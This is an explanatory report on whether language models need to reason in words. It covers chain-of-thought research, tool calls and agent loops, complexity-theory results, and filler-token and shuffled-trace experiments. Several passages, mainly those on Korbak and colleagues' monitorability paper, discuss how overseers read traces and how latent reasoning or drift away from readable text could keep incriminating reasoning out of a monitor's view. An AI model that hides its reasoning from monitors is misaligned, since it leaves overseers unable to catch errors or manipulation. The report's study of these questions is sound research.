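# Whether machines need to reason in words, and what is lost when their reasoning moves into tool use

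## What reasoning traces and tool calls are, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Before answering a question, most current models write out their working, which is often much longer than the answer. In it, they try an approach, correct mistakes and arrive at a result. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought (CoT). Along the way, many models also send requests to outside programs to run a calculation, search the web or edit a file. These requests are called tool calls.

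People who build and oversee such systems read the trace to find out how a model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether the model needs the trace to reach that answer. If hidden computation or executed programs can replace the trace, the readable text could shrink or vanish with no loss of ability, and overseers would have to rely on whatever record remains.

### How a model writes

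Language models process text as numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.) The model then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. The lists pass through a stack of layers, which are sets of arithmetic operations whose exact values come from training. Each layer moves information between the lists (the list for "bank" can change to reflect that "river" came a few words earlier) and passes new lists to the next layer.

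The lists that a layer passes on are called hidden states, or activations. They are hidden because users never see them. Researchers often use "hidden state" for the output of any layer, but some writers, including Quanta Magazine, use it only for the last list that leaves the last layer. A forward pass is one run of the text through the whole stack, and it produces one new token. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks an entry, usually one with a high score.

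The software then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 forward passes. Because each pass takes in everything the model has written so far, the model can write down intermediate steps and use them later.

Within a single pass, information moves only from the first layer to the last. Later passes can look up hidden states from earlier positions in the text, but in the standard design, a result that emerges only in the final layers can get back to the early layers only as a token the model has written. How much this limits the model is part of the dispute.

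### Reasoning traces

The practice of having models write out their working is only a few years old. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that a model with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on a hard problem as on an easy one before it has to produce an output. They trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then the answer, 86. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that sufficiently large models would do something similar without extra training if the prompt contained a few worked examples. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding (*Learning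 to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Models trained in this way are called reasoning models.

Prompting works by giving the model examples to imitate. In one problem from Wei and colleagues, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When the example spelled out its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

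Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward, and here nobody has to supply the steps. To train a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the DeepSeek team had it produce 16 outputs for each question. One rule checked the final answer, against a known solution in mathematics or against test cases in programming. Another rule checked that the working stood in the place set aside for it. If r<sub>i</sub> is the total reward for output i, the training algorithm computes how far that output did better or worse than its siblings:

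$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

It then adjusts the model to make outputs with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct outputs then get an A of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Every token of an output, including the working, gets that output's score, but neither rule depends on the content of the working. In this setup, a trace can consist of anything as long as it tends to come before right answers.

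Such traces can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Outsiders seldom see the raw text. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed users a summary written by a model and withheld the raw trace, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic has a similar policy for its Claude models. According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, depending on the settings, and no setting returns the raw text. The raw traces of leading commercial models can therefore be read mostly by staff at the companies that made them. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them.

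### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model can only produce tokens. It cannot itself look up the weather or open a file. A tool call gets round this by having another program act on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the procedure with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The developer's program sends the model the question together with a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the arguments it takes.
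2. The model produces a structured message in place of an answer. It contains the name of a tool, get_weather, and an argument, the location Paris. At this point nothing has happened in the world; the message is text.
3. The developer's program recognises the message and runs the code behind get_weather.
4. The program adds the result, 25 degrees Celsius, to the text, with an identifier that ties it to the call, and sends everything back to the model.
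5. The model writes its answer, or else another tool call, in which case the procedure goes round again from step 3.

An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software for programming tasks. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before it produces a message for the user with no further call, which ends the loop. Each call and its result are added to the text that the next forward pass takes in, so the model can build on a tool's output as it can on its own reasoning. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine, rather than the final message.

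The tool log is the record of all the calls, with their arguments and results. The made-up transcript below shows it alongside the other parts. In it, a shop owner wants to know her average sale in March. She has given the model a description of her sales file and a tool that runs Python code on it.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The description lists refunds as negative amounts. She asked about sales, so refunds should not pull the average down. Keep the March rows above zero and take the mean. |
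| Tool log (call) | run_python, with the code `m = [r.amount for r in rows if r.month == 3 and r.amount > 0]; print(sum(m) / len(m))` |
| Tool log (result) | `41.2` |
| Reasoning trace | That is £41.20. Mention the refunds. |
| Final answer | The average sale in March was £41.20, not counting refunds. |

Real systems keep the same three parts separate. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight models put the trace, the function calls and the answer into channels called analysis, commentary and final. Once the model has given its final answer, the developer should drop the trace from the model's input for the next turn but can keep the function calls.

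Reasoning traces and tool calls also differ in who can read them. In Bolin's example from Codex, the reasoning appears as a short summary and an encrypted block, while the command the agent ran and its output are in plain text. Sometimes there is no reasoning trace at all. Anthropic lets developers turn thinking off on some models (Claude Sonnet 5, for example, but not Claude Opus 5.5), and the record of a task then consists of tool calls, results and whatever the model writes to the user. In the shop owner's case, the log alone would still contain the condition `r.amount > 0`, but not the reason for it.

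### Three senses of "needed"

Asking whether models need to reason in words raises three separate questions, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

One question is whether a model needs the trace to compute the answer. A test is to stop a trained model from writing anything before it answers a particular problem. If it now fails where it used to succeed, it needed the trace or at least something the trace provided, which might be the content of the steps or only the additional forward passes.

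Another question is whether a model needs written steps to learn a skill, even if it can later use the skill without them, as a child learns to carry digits on paper and later adds in her head. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved at mathematics during reinforcement learning without human-written solutions to copy, but it wrote out its own working throughout. This suggests that human demonstrations are not necessary at that stage, but it does not show whether a model could have learned as much without writing anything.

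The remaining question is whether people need the trace to catch errors or attempts to cheat, even when the model could have managed without it. OpenAI valued o1's chain of thought partly because it hoped to monitor it for signs that the model was manipulating the user, but it said the trace had to be "faithful and legible" for this to work. A faithful trace states what actually produced the answer, though an unfaithful one can still be very useful to the model.

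Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed the extra computation that a chain of thought allows and the "interpretable window" it gives onto the model's behaviour as separate benefits, and added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The two benefits can also conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese within a single trace, which made the trace hard to read. For the model it eventually released, the team added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. The traces became more readable, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward slightly reduced performance.

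### The four views

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sorts positions on the first question into three views, according to whether they attribute reasoning to the written text, the hidden states, or serial computation itself, in which each step needs the result of the step before. He doesn't treat reasoning through tools as a separate view, though he says visible steps regain importance when tool plans can be inspected. This report treats reasoning through tools as a fourth view because it has its own defenders and raises its own problems.

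On the first view, models need written steps because hard problems require long series of intermediate results, which a model stores in the text and reads back later.

A second group agrees that the steps matter but denies that their words do. It argues that the steps help because extra tokens allow extra computation, so meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, could in principle help as much as sentences.

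The third view is that models should reason in their hidden states, the lists of numbers they compute internally. On this view, turning those numbers into a single word at every step wastes computation and discards information, so a model should carry its intermediate results forward as numbers, for instance by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. This is usually called latent reasoning.

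Finally, some people think the model should interpret the problem and set it up, then hand the steps over to programs and tools, because ordinary software does arithmetic exactly and keeps track of which step it is on.

These views concern how to get right answers, and none of them implies a position on oversight. Someone can believe that hidden states are the better medium for reasoning and still oppose building systems that use them, because nobody can yet read a hidden state the way one reads a sentence. Someone who favors tools faces less of a conflict between the two, since every call is logged, but the log records the call itself, and the reason for it may not be recorded anywhere.

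## The case that written steps are needed

The view that models need written steps has a mathematical argument behind it. It comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, and it has three premises:

1. One forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the question is.
2. Some problems need more steps in sequence the longer they get.
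3. Each token a model writes goes back in at the bottom of the network, so writing gives the model more steps in sequence.

If all three hold, a model that answers such a problem straight away will fail once the problem is long enough, however much it is trained.

### One pass is a shallow circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of the text at once. A longer question gives every layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't pass through any more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as making the computation wider but never deeper.

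Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, which have to run one after another. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists proofs that everything a transformer can do in one pass lies in TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the number of bits it uses for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

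TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can count, sort lists and multiply long numbers, but they seem unable to follow a long series of changes in which the effect of each depends on the ones before.

### Five cups and eight swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 4. What order are the cups in now?

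Tracking a light switch through eight flips is easier than tracking the cups, because the order of the flips makes no difference. A shallow circuit can count them all at once and check whether the total is even. The order of the cup swaps does matter. The first two, done as listed, turn ABCDE into BCADE, but in reverse order they give CABDE. "Swap 2 and 5" moves whichever cups are in those positions, which depends on all the earlier swaps, so a tally of the swaps cannot settle the answer. Counting does narrow the answer, because an even number of swaps can reach only 60 of the 120 possible arrangements.

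A written trace makes the puzzle easy:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 3 and 4 | D A B E C |
| 1 and 5 | C A B E D |
| 2 and 4 | C E B A D |

To write any line, the model needs only the line above and the next swap. The work for each line is small, and it stays the same size even if the list has a thousand swaps.

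*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can work this way for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. The cups amount to an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. In the construction, the transformer writes one token per step to name the current state. On the next pass, that token is the latest input, the attention mechanism (the part of each layer that looks up earlier positions) retrieves the next swap from the question, and the rest of the network computes the new state.

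The swaps can also be combined in parallel instead of followed one at a time. One could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, of 5 and 6, and of 7 and 8 all at once, then merge these four results into two and the two into one. This takes three rounds, where the trace took eight lines. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, to about 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers. The argument therefore applies to long lists, since a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle eight swaps.

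### How much power each amount of writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal asked what a transformer can solve if it may write t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. They call this class of problems CoT(t(n)) and compare it with TIME(t(n)), the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Their main result is

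$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. According to the left half, a transformer can imitate any computation of t steps by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine has just changed, and the model reconstructs the machine's memory by looking back through these records. The right half sets a limit. A transformer makes about n + t passes and on each one looks back over at most n + t positions, so an ordinary computer can reproduce the whole run in roughly the square of that number of steps.

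| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | At most, problems that need very little memory; probably not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Every finite automaton, including the cups, and anything a Turing machine can do in a number of steps proportional to n |
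| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few written steps add almost nothing, so the trace has to get longer as the problem does to help much. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound, for the kind of attention that real models use, which keeps a transformer with that many tokens inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

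The limits and abilities in this table depend on different assumptions. The limits require little more than the bound on numerical precision. To prove the abilities, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised attention that gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. They also changed which positions the attention can see and how the network rescales its hidden states. They proved only that suitable settings of the network exist, and they point out that training may not find them. The limits hold for every transformer that fits the model, however it was trained.

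### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that the cup problem lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. The problem belongs to NC<sup>1</sup>, roughly the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of merging rounds did. It is one of the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>, so if TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in that class. Most theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, but such proofs are notoriously hard to find. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals all of P.

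Less depends on this conjecture than one might think. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

A transformer that may write about n<sup>1.01</sup> tokens can therefore solve some problems that no transformer can solve with about n. The proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. It uses the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. A model that writes nothing can do no more than one that writes n tokens, so some problems require writing. The claim that these include simple tracking tasks like the cups does depend on the conjecture.

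Another way to avoid relying on the conjecture is to assume that a model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. One pass then falls into a smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that these circuits cannot even take a majority vote over a long input. Kolaitis and Sengupta find this setting less informative, because a model with so little precision cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text.

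### Testing the limit on trained models

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a close relative of the cup problem. Each problem was a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give their combined effect. Transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about what guessing would give (1/60, or 1.67%).

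They also trained transformers to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Models with two layers could keep track of about the first 8 elements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Beyond that, they lost track. The researchers had shown the models the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the failure.

The theory does not explain why four-layer transformers in their experiments never did better than chance when they wrote down only some of the running results, at regular intervals. A pass that can keep track of 30 elements ought to be able to combine two, so training probably failed to find a solution that the network could in principle compute.

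Full-sized models seem to behave similarly. He and colleagues gave open-weight Qwen3 models the task in words, as rotations of an object. With its full trace, the largest model (32 billion parameters) got 62% right with 4 rotations and 29% with 8. Without a trace, no model got above 3% even with 4 rotations, although a two-layer network can learn to handle 8. Full-sized models evidently need the trace long before they reach the limit set by their depth.

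*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Its idealised model limits how much information can flow from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Under this limit, even deciding whether a list contains more 1s than 0s takes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the list's length, although a circuit can do it with a single majority gate. When the researchers tested leading reasoning models on this and two other tasks, the reasoning traces grew roughly in proportion to the input, and the models failed when given smaller token budgets.

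Nobody knows how well a model could do on ordinary mathematics problems in a single pass. He et al. erased the reasoning traces of four open-weight models just before the answer. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for American school students. These results show that the models depend heavily on their traces, but not that every model would have to, because a model trained to write at length may be unusually bad at answering without it. Researchers would need to measure directly how well models do when they write nothing.

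### Why hard reasoning has to pass through text

If a model has to write out steps to solve hard problems, someone reading the text has a chance of catching misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues for oversight on this basis.

Korbak and colleagues start from the fact that a result from a transformer's late layers can reach the early ones again only as a written token. If a model has 60 layers and a calculation has 200 steps, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the step before, then intermediate results must return from the last layer to the first at least three times, each time as text. The researchers conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its trace as working memory, to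 keep intermediate results for later use.

Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, and they think it justifies less confidence than necessity does, because training could remove it or a model could learn to override it. When a model has to write out its reasoning, a monitor can reliably find some of the information the model used, but the incriminating part could stay in the hidden states. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning.

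All of this assumes that only tokens travel from the top of the network back to the bottom. Latent reasoning removes that restriction, and Korbak and colleagues warn that models built for it might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The rest of the complexity argument would still apply to such models. As He and colleagues point out, a model with a fixed number of hidden steps is a shallow circuit, so the number of steps would have to grow with the problem, as the trace does now.

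### Where traces helped in 2024

If traces matter because they add serial steps, they should help most on tasks that require long calculations and little elsewhere. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, with 1,218 comparisons in all. On average, traces raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or finding shortest paths, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with a trace and 56.1 without.

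They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies, in percent, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Type of task | Direct answer | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning (such as solving a murder mystery) | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

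Part of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

To find out why traces help with formal problems, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning means setting up the equation 1.2 × people = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40. The researchers had models write their plan as a Python program or, for logic puzzles, as a set of formal statements. They then compared three ways of carrying it out. In the first, the model stated the answer straight after the plan. In the second, it worked through the plan step by step in writing. In the third, outside software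 ran the plan, using either a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover.

Most of the gain over a direct answer came from carrying out a plan rather than just having one. Models did much better when they also wrote out the execution, and in most settings the results were better still when outside software executed the plan. The software did better even though the researchers gave no credit for a mathematics plan that failed to run and substituted a random guess for a broken plan on a multiple-choice logic puzzle. Sprague and colleagues called the chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. The comparison supports the claim that these problems require steps in sequence, but it counts against the idea that the model must write those steps itself, at least when someone can state the problem formally.

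### What reasoning models have changed

Sprague and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote out steps because a prompt asked them to. The split between kinds of task has largely survived in later reasoning models. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the benchmark OptimalThinkingBench, on which extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games but does little for factual recall.

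Long traces can even make answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports no clear advantage for reasoning models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what someone in a story believes or wants. Its explanation is that a model can check the intermediate steps of a proof but not those of a guess about another person, so a long trace tends to amplify errors and overwrite a correct first impression. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations with the letters of a word. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse with thinking on when the prompt contained one worked example.

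Some gains have appeared outside mathematics and logic. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the two modes at evaluating other models' answers. In ordinary chat, both modes gave the right verdict in 93% of cases. But in a set of deliberately difficult chats, thinking produced the right verdict in 23% of cases where the non-thinking mode failed.

The bigger change is in how much accuracy depends on the trace. In 2024, prompting models to write a trace added about 28 points to the average mathematics score. The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested lost 52 to 60 points on MATH-500 without their traces. The models, problems and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with developers having trained models to do more of their work in text.

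### Steps or words

A hard problem requires a series of steps in which each can use the result of the one before, but nothing in the theorems requires those steps to be in language. The tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction are labels for states, and for the cups any 120 distinct symbols would work. He et al. state that their results do not require a trace to be faithful or readable. Hidden states that loop back through the network could provide the steps, and so could an outside program. Filler tokens could not, because a row of dots fixed in advance carries no result from the top of the network to the bottom, though it may help in other ways.

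People who defend reasoning in words can reply that a model learns its steps from human writing. During pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. This text includes many proofs, worked exercises and arguments, nearly all in human language and the notations used with it. From them, the model learns which kinds of sentence tend to lead to right answers. Korbak and colleagues call the result a "natural language prior" and say it is why people can usually understand a trace, even though nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

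Reinforcement learning then depends on this head start. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question, so a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail alike. A model that begins with ordinary worked solutions succeeds often enough to improve, whereas one that began with a private code would almost never produce a right answer to learn from.

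This is a good explanation of why traces are in words today, but a weak reason to expect them to stay that way. Once a model succeeds regularly, rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep its traces readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages within a single trace, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes alone drifted away from legible English. They expect the risk to grow as developers use more computing power for this kind of training. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained learned to reason well in bare symbols without ever seeing a sentence. But the researchers had to provide the traces the models learned from, and for most problems people care about, the only large stock of worked examples is what humans have written down.

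## The case that the steps matter but the words do not

On this view, a model's written working should not be read as an explanation, even though it looks like one. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the text a person reads in them. A model needs to carry its progress from one forward pass to the next, and the tokens do this whatever they mean in English. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a group at Arizona State University accepts that a trace can be meaningful, but argues that the meaning may be left over from the human writing in the training data and play no part in producing the answer.

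This view has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, only the extra computation matters, so a row of dots should help as much as a proof. The experiments provide much better support for the weaker version, in which the tokens have to carry intermediate results but can be any symbols.

### Dots in place of working

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that dots are enough for some problems, using a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of items made of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items work because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

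One way to solve the puzzle is to write out the sum of every pair, which here gives 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90, and then look for a third item that cancels one of the sums. The 90 comes from 73 and 27, and 10 cancels it. No pair sum depends on any other, so a model can compute them all at once, one at each dot. In one layer, the model looks up two items from a dot's position and adds them. In the next, it checks whether a third item cancels the sum. At the answer position, it looks for a match in the dots' hidden states, which differ even though the dots themselves are identical.

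Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit items, models with dots got every answer right. Models without dots got 66% right, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of 6 items, models could learn the task without dots.

However, the models needed written steps in training to learn to use the dots, even though they could later work without those steps. When every training example contained only dots, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. The models learned to use the dots when half of the examples had the pair sums written out. When the researchers instead used examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

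### Why dots cannot replace a chain of steps

Dots give a model more places to compute, but the text still passes through the same number of layers. Pfau and colleagues use this to show that filler cannot take a transformer out of TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. A circuit that reproduces one pass over m tokens has a fixed depth and at most about m<sup>c</sup> gates, for some constant c. Adding n<sup>k</sup> dots to a question of n tokens raises the number of gates to about

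$$(n + n^k)^c$$

This is still at most a fixed power of n, and the depth hasn't changed. If most theorists are right that tracking the shuffled cups lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, no practical number of dots will be enough to solve it for long lists of swaps.

Filler may still help with problems inside TC<sup>0</sup>. Attention compares positions in pairs, whereas 3SUM is about triples. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs but 220 triples. If each dot stands for a pair, comparing dots with items covers all the triples. More generally, about n<sup>k</sup> dots are enough for a problem that requires checking every combination of k items from a list of n. The claim that transformers without dots cannot solve such problems is only a conjecture.

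### Filler in large models

In 2024, this seemed to have little practical importance. Earlier tests had found that filler did not help commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, and Pfau and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to benefit from it.

Some newer models do benefit, without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite a test by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together from 18% to 34%. They ran their own tests on two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, putting filler between the question and the answer. These are the accuracies in percent:

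| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall two numerical facts and add them | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, because the model has not yet processed the question at those positions. The effect is not universal, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task but nothing on addition.

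The equations are consistent with the theory even though each step depends on the last, because a network with dozens of layers has room for four dependent steps in a single pass. One problem includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, so the model has to take four steps, from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Brauer and colleagues looked for these intermediate values in DeepSeek V3's hidden states. The values emerged in the same order with and without filler, from earlier layers to later ones, but filler spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value emerged just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room within its ordinary single pass, and the model should still fail on a long enough chain of steps.

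The model uses what it computes at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems that added the same number to two different facts, and copied what the model had stored at 100 dots in the first problem into the second. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the first problem's answer to the second. The low figure suggests that it also relies on information stored elsewhere.

### Traces from the wrong maze

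In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces, or search records, from A\*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze. This kept the form of the traces but removed their connection to the problem.

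The shuffled traces worked at least as well as the correct ones. On mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes, those trained on correct traces 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled traces 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, models trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, and their traces generally described a search through some other maze.

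Reinforcement learning then further weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. The success rate of the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A trace about another maze cannot store intermediate results for the maze being solved, so it must help in some other way, perhaps as filler. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than correctness, because a mix of correct and shuffled traces did worse than either kind alone. But the task is also unusually forgiving, because the model writes the path one move at a time, which gives it many serial steps after the trace ends.

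The more serious limit appears in an appendix, where the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. The columns are types of maze, named after the methods that generate them, and the figures are percentages solved:

| Fine-tuned on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
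| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Shuffled traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

No version solved more than 6% of a fifth type of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, since training on shuffled traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes far above the 1.3% it had managed beforehand. But training on paths alone did so too, and it beat shuffled traces on all of the other four types, narrowly on three and by 23 points on the drunkard's-walk mazes. In the pretrained model, then, an irrelevant trace was no better than no trace, while a correct one added 21 points on depth-first mazes. The researchers caution that Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

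### More words for the same steps

If computation were all that mattered, a model should do better when it spends more tokens on the same plan. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this with 25 models. They sampled many answers to each question and paired a shorter one with another at least 1.5 times as long. A judge model confirmed that both followed the same plan. Both traces were left as the model had produced them.

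The extra length had almost no effect on accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy in 13 independently trained reasoning models was half a percentage point lower with the longer trace. The smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs were the exceptions on that benchmark, gaining about two points. When longer traces were more accurate, the additional text tended to contain checks, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference.

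Wang and Reid also padded short worked solutions with fluent but irrelevant text. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Fuller explanations of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded solutions. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the view.

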